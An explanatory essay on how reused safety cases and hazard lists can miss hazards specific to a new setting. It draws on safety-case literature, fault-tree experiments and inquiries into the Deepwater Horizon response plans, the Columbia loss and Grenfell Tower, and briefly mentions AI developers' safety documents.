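# How reused safety arguments miss hazards specific to a new setting

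## What is a safety argument, and how is one reused?

A safety argument is the chain of claims and evidence that a developer or operator offers to show that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. Rail companies, aircraft makers, nuclear operators and armed forces write them, and in Britain a new system in defence, nuclear power or rail needs one before the authorities will approve it. A new signalling system or reactor control usually resembles an earlier one, so engineers borrow from the earlier argument. They can fill in every section and still leave out context-specific hazards, which are dangers that exist in the new setting or version of a system but did not exist in the one the original argument covered.

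*Safety Cases* (Habli, Alexander and Hawkins) dates the use of safety cases to the nuclear industry of the 1950s. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) links their growth to a run of disasters: the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough factory explosion of 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988. Regulators had mostly relied on detailed codes, and operators showed that a plant was safe by complying with them. *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management* (Kelly, 2003) describes how new rules required operators to make the safety argument themselves. This meant that they also had to identify the dangers.

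A hazard is a condition or behaviour of a system that can lead to harm. In Hawkins's worked example, an infusion pump that gives a patient controlled doses of insulin has three hazards: blood sugar below the safe minimum, blood sugar above the safe maximum, and infection from using the pump. Engineers keep a running list of such hazards, and of what they have done about each one, called the hazard log.

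*SMP11. Hazard Log* (2022), part of the British Ministry of Defence's online safety manual, ASEMS, explains how to keep a hazard log. Engineers should record accidents that could conceivably happen as well as those that already have, and update the log when the design, procedures or operating environment change. They should never delete an entry, but close it and write down why. They should keep the log when the project ends, partly because it may help with similar systems later, so the ministry expects some reuse from the start.

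The safety case is the full document, or set of documents, that contains the safety argument and its evidence. Kelly stresses the difference between the argument and the evidence. In the safety cases he reviewed, he often found hundreds of pages of analysis but little explanation of how it showed that the system was safe, so the reader had to guess at the argument. He warns that a company can have a document called the safety case without having a real safety case. An inquiry reached a similar conclusion about the Nimrod, a British military aircraft lost in Afghanistan in 2006.

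Every safety case also applies only to a particular context. Kelly defines its purpose as arguing that a system is acceptably safe "in a particular context", and he uses an ordinary house brick to show why the last phrase is needed. A brick mortared into a garden wall is harmless enough, but the same brick on the edge of a scaffold could fall on someone on the pavement below. The ministry's official definition, which ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024) reproduces, likewise requires that the system be safe "for a given application in a given environment". A change of environment or role is therefore among the events that should prompt engineers to revise the case.

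Hawkins claims only that the pump is adequately safe for routine use, and he defines each term. A design document specifies the pump, and the user's guide specifies what counts as routine use. "Adequately safe" means that the engineers have reduced the risk from every hazard as low as reasonably practicable, a British test that lets them stop once the cost of reducing the risk further would be out of all proportion to the benefit. If a hospital wanted to use the same pump in a way the guide does not cover, every sentence in the safety case could still be true, but the safety case would not support that use.

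### Reading an argument as a diagram

In a long safety case, it is hard to see which claims support which others. Engineers at the University of York developed the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) in the early 1990s so that they could draw the argument as well as write it. The current rules are in the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) from the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British body for people who work on such systems.

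A simple GSN diagram needs only five kinds of symbol. A goal, in a rectangle, is a claim. A strategy, in a parallelogram, explains how the smaller claims below it together support the larger one above. Context fixes the scope of a claim or the meaning of its terms. An assumption, in an oval marked with an A, is a statement the author relies on but deliberately leaves unsupported. A solution, in a circle at the bottom, refers to evidence such as a fault tree, a chart that traces a failure back to the faults that could combine to cause it. Arrows with solid heads lead from a claim down to its support, and arrows with hollow heads lead to context and assumptions.

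The top goal in Hawkins's diagram for the pump is that the pump is adequately safe for routine use. Three pieces of context are attached to it, each defining one of its terms. Below the goal is the strategy of addressing each credible hazard in turn, with the hazard log attached as context. The strategy leads to three more goals, one per hazard. Engineers keep splitting goals this way until each is small enough to be settled by a piece of evidence.

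SCSC illustrates assumptions with an example that is important for reuse. The strategy is to argue that the engineers have eliminated all hazards, and the assumption, shown in an oval beside it, is "All credible hazards have been identified". If somebody missed a hazard, the top claim can be false even though every claim below it is true. SCSC acknowledges that drawing an argument in GSN does not establish that the argument is true.

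Under the same rules, context and assumptions apply to everything beneath the point where the author attaches them. The author need not repeat them lower down, which keeps diagrams readable, but an engineer who copies only a lower branch can omit the conditions that apply to it. In SCSC's example of what can then go wrong, engineers join an upper claim that requires some property to hold seven days a week to a supporting argument that covers operations from Monday to Friday. The supporting argument may be sound for weekdays, but it doesn't support the whole claim.

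### From cut-and-paste to templates

Engineers reuse safety arguments in four main ways. They paste text from an old safety case into a new one, fill in a template, argue that the new system is similar enough to an old one already accepted, or cite old test results as evidence for the new one. A single safety case may contain all four.

Pasting takes the least effort. When engineers carry text across without checking it against the new case, the result is boilerplate. Kelly and McDermid (1997), in *Safety Case Construction and Reuse Using Patterns*, set out to replace such informal habits with something more systematic, and the fullest statement of their complaint is a list of six problems in Kelly and McDermid's *Safety Case Patterns*. Cut-and-paste between projects was already commonplace, they reported. Two of the problems bear directly on safety:

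- The new context may differ from the old one, so that critical assumptions no longer hold.
- Nobody can easily tell where an argument has been before, so a faulty one can spread from project to project.

The other four problems have more to do with waste. Engineers miss good opportunities to reuse an argument. Reuse is haphazard, and project managers cannot plan around it. Different projects argue the same point in needlessly different ways, and nobody writes down what made the successful arguments work. Kelly and McDermid wanted reuse to be more common and better controlled.

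Their remedy was the safety case pattern, a general safety argument with blanks for the facts of a particular system. Filling in the blanks is called instantiation. They took the idea from software designers, who got it from the architect Christopher Alexander's attempts to write down what makes a place, such as a courtyard, pleasant or lifeless. One of their simplest patterns has the claim "{System X} is Safe" at the top. Below it are the claim "{Function Y} is safe", which the engineer repeats for every safety-related function, and a claim that the functions either do not interact or interact harmlessly.

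Kelly and McDermid required each pattern to have a written description as well as a diagram. The description had to cover the pattern's purpose, the conditions for using it, the work left over afterwards and the likely pitfalls. Above all, it had to state where engineers should apply the pattern and where they should not. Kelly and McDermid thought that stating where not to apply it was "perhaps more importantly" needed for safety, because otherwise people would apply patterns in ignorance.

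This safeguard is sensible, but its inventors made rather limited use of it. Their full example is a pattern about reducing risks as low as reasonably practicable. Its entry on applicability lists the principle an industry must accept and the definitions an engineer needs, but gives no example of a system or setting where the pattern would be wrong. A later template, in Hawkins and Kelly's *A Software Safety Argument Pattern Catalogue*, is for use whenever a safety case needs a software safety argument, which rules out almost nothing.

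In the same template, the top claim is that "{software Y} is acceptably safe to operate within {system Z}", and there are further blanks for the operating context and for the hazards to which the software may contribute. The assumption that "All system hazards have been correctly identified" has no blank. Hawkins and Kelly make this an assumption because identifying those hazards is a job for whoever analyses the whole system, and they accept it only if someone demonstrates it in that analysis. But an engineer can fill in every blank without having to examine the assumption. SCSC adapts the template for aircraft software and fills it in for a fuel control program, keeping the assumption word for word.

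SCSC uses the name "template argument" only for a narrower case, in which a table of data fills every blank and no part of the argument remains to be developed. This format saves pages of repetition, but SCSC notes that a reader may be unable to tell whether an empty row is deliberate or an oversight.

It is hard to know how widely engineers use patterns. Habli and colleagues found very little reported reuse, particularly between organisations, which they attribute mainly to how few people publish their experience. They also rate the evidence for the value of safety cases in general as poor, but acknowledge that the studies needed to provide it are difficult and expensive.

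### Comparison arguments and old test evidence

In a comparison argument, the engineer starts from an accepted system and argues only about the differences. *Safety Cases for Software Application Reuse*, by Fenelon, Kelly and McDermid, works through several such arguments using the safety case for a protection system at Dungeness B, a British nuclear power station. The system "trips", or shuts down, the reactor when temperature readings cross certain limits. Engineers had changed some of those limits late in development, and the paper assesses in retrospect how much of the original safety case still held after each change.

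One change reduced the permitted spread between the highest and lowest temperature readings. The comparison works here because a tighter limit can cause more shutdowns but never fewer, and the change affects only one part of the software. The limit is also stored in separate memory, so the earlier tests of the code still apply. The engineers could keep the old case and add a short supplement, which the study calls a "delta".

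Another change raised the temperature at which the reactor trips, and the old safety case was harder to extend to this change. The reactor had never run between the old limit and the new one, so Fenelon and colleagues judged that appealing directly to its good record at lower temperatures was inadequate. They thought the most likely solution was a period of running at the new limit under closer monitoring before anyone treated it as routine.

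Even a small change to a program can stop old test results from fully applying to it. In their example, engineers change the program's trip value and recompile it. If the compiled code is bit-for-bit identical apart from that number, the earlier test results carry over. But if the value changes from 127 to 128, which is a power of two, the compiler may replace an ordinary comparison with a faster bit-shift operation, and may then rearrange other code to suit. The old tests would then have exercised a program with a different structure, so the engineers would need new tests to cover the difference.

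Even if software is unchanged, reliability figures from its old environment no longer apply if a new environment puts different demands on it, or the same demands in different proportions. SCSC adds the case of tests run on a processor with a different speed from the one in the finished product. The Ministry of Defence says that a contractor who relies on data from previous use should show that the data apply to the updated system.

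Fenelon and colleagues admit they cannot say what makes a change small, or when a series of small changes stops being small. They expect their method to fail when a change conflicts with an assumption that nobody wrote down, which might happen at the first change or might still not have happened after several hundred.

### The documents AI developers publish

AI developers have their own kinds of safety documents. A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. A system card is a long report on the safety testing of a major AI release. A model card is shorter and covers a model's uses, limits, training and test results. Researchers have also begun to write templates for full AI safety cases. A developer preparing a new release usually has the previous model's documents and can copy text from them,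 compare the new model with the old one, or cite tests it ran on the old one.

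## How can a copied argument look complete and still miss a hazard?

Engineers who reuse a safety argument usually also reuse its list of hazards. They then have to support some version of the claim "all identified hazards are mitigated", where mitigating a hazard means removing it or making an accident acceptably unlikely. They can fully prove this claim while the new system remains dangerous, because the hazards may have been identified for a different setting and the list may omit those specific to the new one.

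In *Arguing from Hazard Analysis in Safety Cases*, Gleirscher and Carlan (2017) use a train door controller to try out a template for arguing from hazard mitigation. They start from four requirements taken from an earlier study of hazards to the whole train. The doors must stay locked while the train is moving, and the train must not move while they are unlocked. The doors must not hurt anyone standing in the doorway. People must be able to open them by hand once the train has stopped in an emergency.

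Gleirscher and Carlan use these requirements to derive dangerous events, such as "train departs with open doors". They trace each event to its causes and attach a design change to each cause. For example, the train might leave with a door open if the main position sensor and the extra infrared sensors all failed, so the engineers fit more robust sensors and verify that they work.

Suppose an operator then buys the same doors for a line where some platforms are shorter than the train. The train stops, the driver releases the doors, and a passenger in the last carriage steps out and falls onto the track. The doors met all four requirements. Gleirscher and Carlan did not offer their simplified example for such a line, but an engineer who used it there could complete every part of the argument with sound evidence.

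Laid out in order, the reasoning runs like this:

1. Engineers study the first system and list the hazards they find.
2. They mitigate every hazard on the list and collect evidence that they have done so.
3. A second team copies the list into the safety case for a new system.
4. The second team checks that each mitigation also works in the new system. "All identified hazards are mitigated" is now true there too.
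5. The second team concludes that the new system is acceptably safe.

Step 5 assumes that the list of hazards is complete, an assumption for which Hawkins and Kelly's template has no blank. The team has shown that every hazard on the list is under control, but safety requires control of every hazard the new system actually has. The first implies the second only if the list includes all of those hazards, and nobody has checked that it does.

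The claim also becomes easier to prove as the list gets shorter, and a true claim stays true when an entry is deleted. If the list is empty, the claim is vacuously true, because there are no listed hazards left unmitigated. A team that hardly looked for hazards can therefore produce a tidier safety case than one that searched thoroughly.

Reviewers may not notice that a hazard is missing. They can check that every listed hazard has a mitigation and every mitigation has evidence, but nothing in the argument points to a hazard that was never listed. Trials of argument templates can have the same weakness. When Gleirscher and Carlan tried an early version of their template on 18 master's students, four of the six groups could use it directly to build an argument from their own analyses. This is encouraging evidence that people can use the template, but a group with an incomplete list of hazards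 could have used it just as well.

### A worked example

A template might list 20 hazards, 18 of which apply at a new site. The site also has two hazards that are not on the template. The engineers mitigate the 18 and write "not applicable" beside the other two entries, which gives the impression that someone adapted the form to the site. All 20 entries now have an answer, but the form still omits the two hazards that were never on the template.

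After mitigation, each of the 18 listed hazards has a one-in-a-million chance of causing an accident in a given year. Each of the two new hazards has a chance of one in a thousand. With probabilities this small, simply adding them is accurate enough:

- The 18 listed hazards together: 18 × 0.000001 = 0.000018 per year.
- The two unlisted hazards together: 2 × 0.001 = 0.002 per year.
- All 20 hazards: 0.002018 per year.

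The template covers 18 of the site's 20 hazards, or 90%, but only about 1% of the risk. The two unlisted hazards account for the other 0.002 ÷ 0.002018, or about 99%. Anyone who added up the risks in the document would expect an accident about once in 55,000 years, but the true rate is about once in 500 years.

The result depends on the new hazards being much more dangerous than the old ones. If each new hazard also had a one-in-a-million chance, only 10% of the risk would lie outside the document. That share would reach half if each had a chance of nine in a million. A large gap is plausible, though, because the figure for the listed hazards already reflects engineers' work to reduce them, and nobody has worked on the new ones. Reducing the listed hazards further would increase the share of the remaining risk that comes from the unlisted ones.

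Further work would reduce the total risk more if it went into finding the new hazards. If the engineers halved the risk from all 18 listed hazards again, the total would fall by less than half of one percent. If they found one of the new hazards and reduced its risk to one in a million, the total would fall by almost half.

The copied list may still have been very useful. If each of the 18 hazards also started with a yearly chance of one in a thousand, working through the list cut the total risk from about 20 in a thousand to about two in a thousand. The engineers were right to use the list, but they would be wrong to treat the completed list as evidence that no other hazards exist.

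### What a clean document is worth as evidence

A document that lists no unresolved hazards should reassure a manager only to the extent that such a document is more likely when there is no hazard than when there is one.

Suppose one in five sites of a certain kind has a serious local hazard that is not on the standard form. Before seeing any paperwork, a manager should put the chance of that hazard at any one site at 20%. Staff at 1,000 such sites fill in the copied form, and it comes out clean at all of them because no question on it concerns the local hazard. The hazard is still present at 200 of those sites, so after seeing a clean form, the manager should still put the chance at 20%.

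Now suppose someone surveys each site instead, and the surveys find 70% of these hazards and never raise a false alarm. The surveyors find the hazard at 140 of the 200 dangerous sites and miss it at 60. The 800 safe sites also get clean reports, so there are 860 clean reports in total. The chance of a hazard at a site with a clean report is 60 ÷ 860, or about 7%.

The same calculation with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, is:

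(0.2 × 0.3) ÷ (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 1) = 0.06 ÷ 0.86 ≈ 0.07

The 0.3 is the chance that a survey finds no hazard when one is present. For the copied form, that chance is 1, so the formula gives the 20% that the manager started with.

Even a mediocre survey can be useful. If it also raised a false alarm at one safe site in ten, a clean report would still lower the chance of a local hazard to about 8%. The copied form could be made slightly informative too, by adding a box for other hazards. If staff used the box to report one local hazard in ten, a clean form would lower the chance from 20% to about 18%.

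Repeating a check helps only if the second check can find what the first one missed. A second, equally good and independent survey would reduce the chance from 7% to about 2%. But if the second surveyor used the first one's notes as a checklist and missed the same hazards, the chance would stay at 7%. With the copied form, the chance would stay at 20% even if three more managers signed it.

The form is most harmful when people mistake it for a survey. A manager who made that mistake would think the chance of a local hazard was 7% when it was almost three times as high.

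### Probative blindness

Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*, call an activity probatively blind ("probative" means providing proof) if it gives people "subjective confidence in safety disproportionate to the knowledge it provides about real problems". They distinguish between making a system safer, finding out how safe it is and demonstrating its safety to others. A copied list of hazards can prompt engineers to take useful precautions and reassure a regulator without anyone learning anything new about the site.

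An instance is a particular safety activity that people intended or expected to provide new information, but that left the organisation's beliefs about safety unchanged. This excludes an analysis that nobody carried out and a warning that managers believed but failed to act on.

The last condition needs care because a thorough survey of a safe site also leaves everyone believing, rightly, that the site is safe. Rae and Alexander's test is whether the activity could have changed anyone's belief, and a form that comes out clean in every case could not. But an accident report usually shows only that beliefs did not change, and it is much harder to establish that they could not have changed.

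Rae and Alexander looked for instances in the official reports on four accidents. They listed the safety activities each report described and set aside those with a better explanation.

The Boeing 787 is the closest of the four cases to reuse. In January 2013 the lithium-ion batteries failed on two 787s, one parked at Boston's Logan airport and one in flight. One cell had short-circuited and overheated, and the overheating spread to neighbouring cells. The battery manufacturer, GS Yuasa, had more than 14,000 cells of similar design in service, and none had overheated in this way. It had concluded that a short circuit would not spread, based on one documented test in which engineers drove a steel nail through a cell. The test used a development unit instead of the final battery, ran below the maximum operating temperature, and did not fully represent the installation on the aircraft.

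Thales, which designed the battery subsystem, used GS Yuasa's figures in its analysis. Boeing used Thales's analysis, and the Federal Aviation Administration reviewed Boeing's. Rae and Alexander describe the result as an inverted pyramid. Four organisations had apparently found the battery safe, but the later ones mostly repeated the earlier conclusion, like the managers who add their signatures to the copied form. The assessment put the chance that a cell would vent smoke at well under one in a million per flight hour, but both batteries failed within the first 52,000 flight hours.

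NASA reused a conclusion from flight to flight in much the same way before it lost the space shuttle Columbia in 2003. Insulating foam had come off the shuttle's fuel tank on several earlier missions. After one of them, NASA closed the matter as an "accepted risk" in a report that seems to have been little more than a line in a hazard log. Engineers relied on that report when they reviewed a later flight, and the review for Columbia's last flight was based partly on that earlier review.

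The middle review also included a calculation that gave a 99% chance that no foam would come off the same area. The calculation left out several known losses and assumed that flights with no record of foam loss had none. A review after the accident put the chance of losing foam there at 10%, about ten times the 1% implied by the earlier calculation. On Columbia's last flight, the foam struck the left wing and damaged the heat shield, and the shuttle broke up on its return.

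The Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010 after gas escaped from the well, killing 11 people. Analysts had written a 472-page risk assessment of the control system for the blowout preventer, the device that was supposed to seal the well. Investigators later found that the device had failed because the drill pipe had buckled and become hard to cut. The assessment did not consider this possibility, and the investigators thought that most analyses of similar equipment probably didn't either. If so, the analysts could have compared their assessment with others and still not noticed the omission.

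The fourth case is an Australian government scheme to insulate homes. In February 2009, representatives of the installation industry told officials that people had died fitting reflective foil insulation in New Zealand. Officials and outside consultants then held a series of risk workshops. Their risk register, completed in April, did not include training, competence or workplace safety, so the officials finished the process less aware of the danger than when they started. The scheme also changed that month. The government had planned to use a few large contractors, but now it would pay householders directly, and they could hire small firms. A project officer told the risk consultant that many of the original risks had become redundant or had changed significantly, but the officials did not update the register. Four young installers died over the following year, two of them electrocuted after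 metal staples went into foil.

Rae and Alexander suggest seven conditions that lead to probative blindness. One is a strong belief that the system is already safe, which GS Yuasa had after 14,000 cells without an incident. Another is a shift of attention from safety to compliance. They found "compliance" 58 times in the official American report on the 787 fire, and "risk" only 18 times. People may also regard a safety activity as successful when it finds no problems, or managers may want certainty and closure more than an accurate answer.

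The other three conditions have more to do with how organisations arrange the work. The analysts may lack the skill or resources. The engineer who estimated the damage to Columbia had used the modelling program only twice before and had doubts about using it on such a large piece of foam. Safety staff may be too far from the people who design or operate the system; GS Yuasa knew a great deal about batteries but much less about aircraft. Finally, by the time analysts are able to discover a problem, the organisation may find it too expensive or embarrassing to fix.

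Copying a document can create several of these conditions at once. The new team starts with an argument that somebody has already accepted, so its members are more inclined to believe the system is safe. The argument's writers may never have seen the new site. And the team can finish the job by filling in the empty boxes on the form, without finding anything out.

This account is plausible, but Rae and Alexander present its causal claims only as cautious hypotheses. They chose four large disasters because the records were good, took the causal claims in the accident reports at face value, and did not compare the projects with similar ones that ended well. They also think the seven conditions exist in many organisations, perhaps most, so we cannot tell from four disasters how much any one condition increases the danger. They also cite an estimate by Barton and Rae that only about 20% of accidents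 involve a hazard that safety work could reasonably have been expected to identify but did not.

### The fault-tree experiments

In *Fault Trees* (1978, reprinted 2012), the psychologists Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein tested whether people notice when something important is missing from a list of dangers. They showed participants a fault tree of reasons a car might fail to start, with whole branches removed from some copies.

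The full tree had six main branches: the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief. A seventh was labelled "all other problems". One group of students saw the full tree. A second group saw it without the starting system, ignition and mischief branches, and a third saw it without the battery, fuel and engine branches.

Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein's *Facts vs. Fears* (1980) reproduces the instructions. The participants had to imagine 100 trips delayed by at least a minute because the car would not start, and estimate how many of the delays were due to each branch. They were also warned that the named branches probably did not cover every possibility.

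Students who saw the full tree attributed 39% of delays to the starting system, ignition and mischief combined, and 7.8% to "all other problems". If the students who could not see those three branches had noticed what was missing, they would have attributed about 46.8% to other problems. They attributed 14%. The psychologists repeated the experiment with professional mechanics, who had about 15 years of experience on average.

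| Group | People | Share given to "all other problems" | Share expected from the full-tree group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, full tree | 93 | 7.8% | |
| Students, no starting system, ignition or mischief | 29 | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students, no battery, fuel or engine | 26 | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics, full tree | 13 | 6.0% | |
| Mechanics, no starting system, ignition or mischief | 16 | 21.5% | 44.1% |

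People assigned most of the missing branches' share to the branches they could still see. Students who saw the full tree blamed the battery for about 26% of the delays, but the figure rose to 43% when three other branches were removed. In a second study, people who saw a pruned tree also thought a car was less likely overall to fail to start. This is particularly worrying for safety work, because leaving out causes of failure can make the whole system look more reliable.

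With the same three branches missing, the students moved about 16% of the missing share into "all other problems", and the mechanics moved about 41%. Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the omissions as ordinary people, which slightly understates the difference. Groups of 13 and 16 are too small to settle whether expertise helps, but the difference is in the direction one would expect if it does.

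The benchmark comes from the opinions of other participants, not from records of real breakdowns. The experiment therefore shows that people's answers depend heavily on how the tree is drawn, but not which answers were closest to the truth.

Psychologists have also disagreed about why it happens. The original explanation was availability, meaning that people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. "All other problems" brings very few specific faults to mind compared with "ignition system". Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested this explanation against two others in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*.

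One explanation was ambiguity, since some faults could belong to more than one branch. A person who cannot see an ignition branch might count a bad electrical connection under the battery without having forgotten it. The other explanation was credibility. People may assume that whoever drew the tree included the important branches, and it would then be sensible to give a low figure for everything else, even though their trust was misplaced. This explanation is attractive for safety documents because readers often have good reason to trust the original author.

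Russo and Kolzow varied how credible the story behind the fault tree was, and separately examined how people thought of causes and how they sorted them into categories. Availability was a widespread problem, and any ambiguity that a tree's designers could not remove made it worse. Russo and Kolzow could not trace any of the underestimation to credibility, even though participants had clear ideas about what a credible fault tree should look like. Their results mostly add to the original explanation rather than overturn it, and suggest that telling readers to be more suspicious of a document's author may not help much.

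*Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* (2000) raises a more serious objection to the simple version of availability, in which people judge by how many examples they can think of. In one of its four experiments, people who came up with fewer reasons for a failure gave a larger share to "all other problems" than people who came up with more, which is the opposite of what the simple version predicts. The suggested explanation is that coming up with many reasons felt difficult, and people took that as a sign that other problems were rare.

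This pattern held for people who knew relatively little about the subject, while those who knew more relied on the content of what they remembered. The more knowledgeable people still gave too little weight to the missing branches, but they were more accurate than the novices, which fits the mechanics' results. If the same thing happens in hazard workshops, asking inexperienced staff to list as many extra hazards as possible could make them more confident that nothing is missing.

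### From mechanics to safety engineers

A student estimating percentages from a chart has a different task from an engineer preparing a safety case, who can visit the site, consult colleagues and use methods designed to prompt new ideas. The experiments did not give people a document copied from another system or ask them to search for the missing branches. They show that people underestimate what a list leaves out, but not how often a trained team with time to investigate would miss the omissions.

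The experiment was easier than real safety work in one respect, though. The participants knew that the tree was probably incomplete, and they had a labelled place for whatever was missing. Engineers filling in a template may not know that it is incomplete, and the template may have no place for a missing hazard.

In *Engineering judgement in reliability and safety and its limits*, Strigini (1996) reviews psychological research of this kind and what it means for people who assess the safety of software and other complex products. He warns that it is hard to accept theories based on small experiments as true of people in general, let alone of a particular expert, and he admits that his sources favour a pessimistic view of human judgement. He uses the experiments only as counterexamples to the idea that intuitive judgement can generally be trusted. An assessor would then need a specific reason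 to trust a particular expert on a particular problem.

According to Strigini, experts know more facts and more rules for solving familiar problems, and they are good at spotting flaws of a kind they have met before. But they seem to make the same kinds of mistakes as everyone else when they have to reason through an unfamiliar problem. Their typical error is to apply a well-learned rule in the wrong situation.

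Errors of omission are especially hard to spot. Strigini thinks that an expert who judges a fault tree to be complete is probably relying on what complete trees for similar problems have looked like. That could make a reused tree unusually convincing, because it probably was complete for a similar problem and so contains everything the expert has learned to look for. The expert has had no practice in noticing when a hazard new to the site is missing.

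People can learn to judge better if they see enough cases and find out when they were wrong. Safety engineers seldom get that kind of feedback about rare accidents. In the worked example, two unlisted hazards made an accident more than a hundred times as likely as the document implied. Even so, an engineer who worked at that site for 40 years would have about a 92% chance of never seeing one.

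## What did inquiries find where risk documents were copied between sites?

Investigators examined copied or generic risk documents after three disasters: the 2010 Gulf of Mexico oil spill, the 2015 Shoreham Airshow crash on England's south coast, and the 2017 Grenfell Tower fire in London. The Gulf and Grenfell documents contained text that plainly belonged somewhere else. The Shoreham risk assessment was generic, but investigators did not report that it had been copied. None of the investigations traced deaths or damage to a copied sentence. The copied passages mostly showed that nobody had read the documents carefully, and the more serious gaps were elsewhere.

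### The Gulf of Mexico spill plans

Oil companies that drill in the Gulf need a plan for responding to spills. After the Deepwater Horizon explosion, a committee of the US House of Representatives asked BP, ExxonMobil, Chevron, ConocoPhillips and Shell for theirs. Each plan was more than 500 pages long, and one contractor, The Response Group, had written all five. Committee members questioned executives from the five companies on 15 June 2010, while BP's well was still leaking. The transcript, *Drilling Down on America's Energy Future* (House Committee on Energy and Commerce, 2010), is the best guide to what the plans contained, because later accounts disagree.

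Edward Markey, who chaired the hearing, said that the plans had covers in different colours but that the content was "90 percent identical". He did not explain how the committee had measured this, so the figure is best treated as rough. The examples are more convincing. BP's plan for a leak that nobody could shut off at its source was to activate the response plan and "assemble a team of technical experts". ExxonMobil's plan had the same sentence with its own name in place of BP's, and the Chevron and ConocoPhillips plans had the same text too.

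Two mistakes made the plans notorious. Some listed walruses among the Gulf's sensitive wildlife, although walruses have not lived there for millions of years. Some also gave a telephone number for Dr Lutz, a University of Miami expert who had died in 2005, four years before ExxonMobil filed its plan.

It is easy to get the impression that all five companies made both mistakes. Two weeks after the hearing, the committee's chairmen wrote to the four companies other than BP, Shell among them, that "these" plans included walruses and a dead scientist. The press release about the letters, the Select Committee on Energy Independence and Global Warming's *Waxman, Markey, Stupak Question Oil Companies on Spill Response Plans* (2010), even turned Lutz into several "long-deceased experts". At the hearing, Markey had given lower numbers and named the companies:

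| Company | Walruses in the plan | Dr Lutz in the plan |
|---|---|---|
| BP | Yes | Yes |
| ExxonMobil | Yes | Yes |
| ConocoPhillips | Yes | Yes |
| Chevron | Yes | No |
| Shell | No | No |

Rex Tillerson, the head of ExxonMobil, agreed that both mistakes were embarrassing. He said the walruses came from a larger study of marine mammals that companies used when preparing regional plans, and that regulations prescribed much of the plans' content. John Watson of Chevron likewise pointed to guidelines from the Minerals Management Service (MMS), the federal agency that regulated offshore drilling. Tillerson said Dr Lutz's work had not died with him and that the telephone numbers in the plan were all valid. James Mulva of ConocoPhillips said the company relied on the university more than on any one person there, but he accepted that the plans needed updating more often.

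Tillerson had a better defence of the similarity itself. The companies shared boats, floating barriers and oil skimmers, so their plans called on the same equipment whichever company's well had failed. He thought the industry should have a single plan. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *House panel cites similarities in majors' spill plans* (2010), the congressman Parker Griffith similarly suggested that hospital emergency rooms across the country probably have similar plans too. This argument is reasonable, because two companies that would get the same boats from the same contractor gain nothing by describing them in different words.

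Shared equipment creates its own hazard, which is hard to see in any one company's plan. All five companies relied on the Marine Spill Response Corporation, which by June was using its equipment on BP's spill. If a second well had blown out that month, its owner would have called for boats that were already working for BP. Each plan could be accurate on its own even though all five depended on the same boats. In their letters, the chairmen asked the other four companies what equipment they would have left and whether they intended to revise their plans.

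The plans were also much too optimistic about a large spill. BP's plan put the company's capacity at 250,000 barrels a day, about six times the upper estimate of the leak cited by committee members, which was 40,000. On the day of the hearing, BP was capturing about 15,000. ExxonMobil's worst case was about 166,000 barrels a day, and Congressman Bart Stupak asked how the company could handle that with the contractor BP was already using. Tillerson replied that when such spills happen, "we are not well equipped to deal with them". He said the MMS and the Coast Guard required companies to use a set method to calculate the worst case, and that the permit had never guaranteed that oil would stay off the shore.

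The plans did not deal adequately with leaks from deepwater wells, a far more important failing than overlooking the absence of walruses. Nobody had a reliable way to stop such a leak, and the companies could not collect the escaping oil fast enough. Four of the plans covered this problem with the same sentence about assembling experts. Shell had not supplied a plan for controlling a blown-out well, but said it would use techniques that had already failed at BP's well.

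The copying did not cause the blowout, since a response plan applies only afterwards, and nothing at the hearing suggested that the mention of walruses or the telephone number delayed the clean-up. Lamar McKay of BP said that the response plans had been the foundation of a fairly effective effort on the water. A new plan would have had to rely on the same limited equipment. It might still have helped if having to explain how BP would stop a leak at this particular well had led its author to discover that the company did not know. This is a guess that the committee did not establish.

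A month after the hearing, journalists found a clearer case of text reused between sites. The consulting firm R.E.M. Solutions had written environmental analyses for three other companies, Rooster Petroleum, Tana Exploration and Marathon Oil, whose drill sites were hundreds of miles apart. McClatchy Newspapers' *Gulf spill raises questions about role of oil consultants* (2010) reports that the three documents had different names, locations and coordinates but the same footnotes and the same overly optimistic projections. Each repeated 11 times that a spill was unlikely to have an impact because the industry had proven equipment for responding to one. All three also had the stray word "emissions" in the same sentence about effects on the seabed.

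The MMS approved all three plans and exempted the projects from further environmental review. Officials at the Department of the Interior, which oversaw the MMS, said the law gave the agency only 30 days to approve or reject a plan. They also said that the companies were ultimately responsible for what they submitted, and that no federal guidelines or licences applied to the consultants. The MMS had approved BP's plan for the Deepwater Horizon well in the same period, although that plan listed no consultants among its authors.

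The American Petroleum Institute, which lobbies for the industry, said it could not tell whether the matching documents were a problem or a legitimate use of similar language for similar situations. That is a fair reply about the general wording, and McClatchy did not identify a specific hazard that the analyses missed or report a spill at any of the three sites. But the repeated typing error is hard to defend that way, because it suggests that nobody corrected the text between one site and the next. The regulator still accepted the text as an analysis of each site.

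### The Grenfell Tower fire risk assessments

A fire at Grenfell Tower killed 72 people on 14 June 2017. The Royal Borough of Kensington and Chelsea owned the tower, and a separate body, the Tenant Management Organisation (TMO), managed it. English law required a fire risk assessment of the building. From 2010 the TMO relied on one self-employed assessor, Carl Stokes, who became responsible for assessing all 650 of its properties. He assessed the tower five times between December 2010 and June 2016.

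The Grenfell Tower Inquiry (2024) found that Stokes copied text from one assessment of the tower to the next whenever he thought nothing had changed. He also copied from assessments of other buildings. In the "Pest control" section of his October 2014 assessment, he reported on the condition of pigeon netting on balconies, which Grenfell Tower did not have. The passage appeared again in both of his 2016 assessments. He told the inquiry that he had not reread the section because he had known nothing had changed in relation to pest control. He had not read through the finished documents before sending them either.

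Nobody at the TMO noticed the copying. Janice Wray, its health and safety manager, was responsible for fire safety at all 650 properties and described herself as "spread very thinly". She said she read every assessment, but the inquiry doubted she had read them with any care. It called the copying "lazy and careless" and said it undermined the authority of the assessments.

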